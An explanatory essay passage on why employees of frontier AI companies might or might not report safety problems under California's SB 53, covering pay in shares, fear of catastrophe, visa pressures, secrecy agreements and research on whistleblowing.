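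SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. Even if California paid 30 per cent of the maximum penalty for one violation, a whistleblower would get $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo put at risk. AIWI notes that staff may be able to use the SEC's programme if they have evidence that their company seriously misled its shareholders, but many safety problems won't fit that description.

Paying employees partly in shares can also encourage them to stay silent. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) found that companies gave ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their finances, and that the misreporting companies that gave more options were less likely to face a whistleblower's allegation. Frontier AI companies pay staff partly in shares for ordinary commercial reasons, but this could still discourage a worried engineer from speaking up.

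Strong convictions may do less to make employees report wrongdoing than people expect. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) combined 26 samples totaling 18,781 people and found that personal characteristics, working conditions and the type of wrongdoing were all better predictors of whether people said they would report it than of whether they actually did. So even if a survey found that frightened AI staff were more willing to report their employer, it might greatly overstate how many would.

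### How fear of catastrophe could affect reporting

Someone who thinks a model could kill millions of people has a reason to report a skipped test, and Kokotajlo's case fits this explanation. He told The New York Times in 2024 that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70 per cent, and he had been willing to give up nearly $2 million to keep his right to say so. But the public would not know about a colleague who had the same fear, signed the agreement and kept the shares. Studying only those who spoke may therefore overstate how much fear leads employees to report.

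Fear alone also gives an employee little to report, because SB 53 protects reports of a specific danger or a violation, not a general belief that superintelligence will end badly. An engineer who expects human extinction within ten years may have no evidence the attorney general could act on. A falsified test result would be such evidence, even if the employee who found it wasn't worried about AI.

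Staff who fear catastrophe may also prefer to confide in people the law doesn't cover. If they share the distrust of the US government that AI researchers expressed in 2019, they may take a worry about a model to researchers at METR or Redwood Research, who understand it, before they consider calling a state hotline.

The same fear can be a reason to keep quiet. Suppose an engineer expects to have a say in the release of a much more dangerous model next year. If she reports a minor breach now, she may lose her job or be left out of that decision. The more she fears the later model, the more she has to lose by reporting today. If she also thinks her employer is the safest frontier company, she has another reason to keep quiet, because a scandal might help a more reckless rival.

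Whether frightened employees report their concerns may therefore depend on how much they still trust their employer. Saunders and Kokotajlo said they had lost that trust, and they campaigned publicly for a law their former company opposed. Korbak and two colleagues described the risks as similarly serious, but even after OpenAI fired them, they addressed their complaint to its safety committees and wrote that they were proud to have worked there. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, and those three may also have had legal reasons to be polite.

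Staff face other pressures, whatever they believe about extinction. An engineer on an H-1B visa, a common American work permit for skilled foreigners, usually has 60 days after losing a job to find another employer, change status or leave the country. Secrecy agreements can frighten employees even when a court would not enforce them, because few want to pay a lawyer to find out. Loyalty to colleagues may matter as much as either, since reporting a problem can delay a project that friends have worked on for a year.

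To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare employees who are equally worried but differ in what they could lose, such as citizens and visa holders, or staff who have sold their shares and staff who cannot yet sell. A private company largely controls when its staff can sell their shares, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it. But once they have sold, they may be rich enough to risk their jobs.
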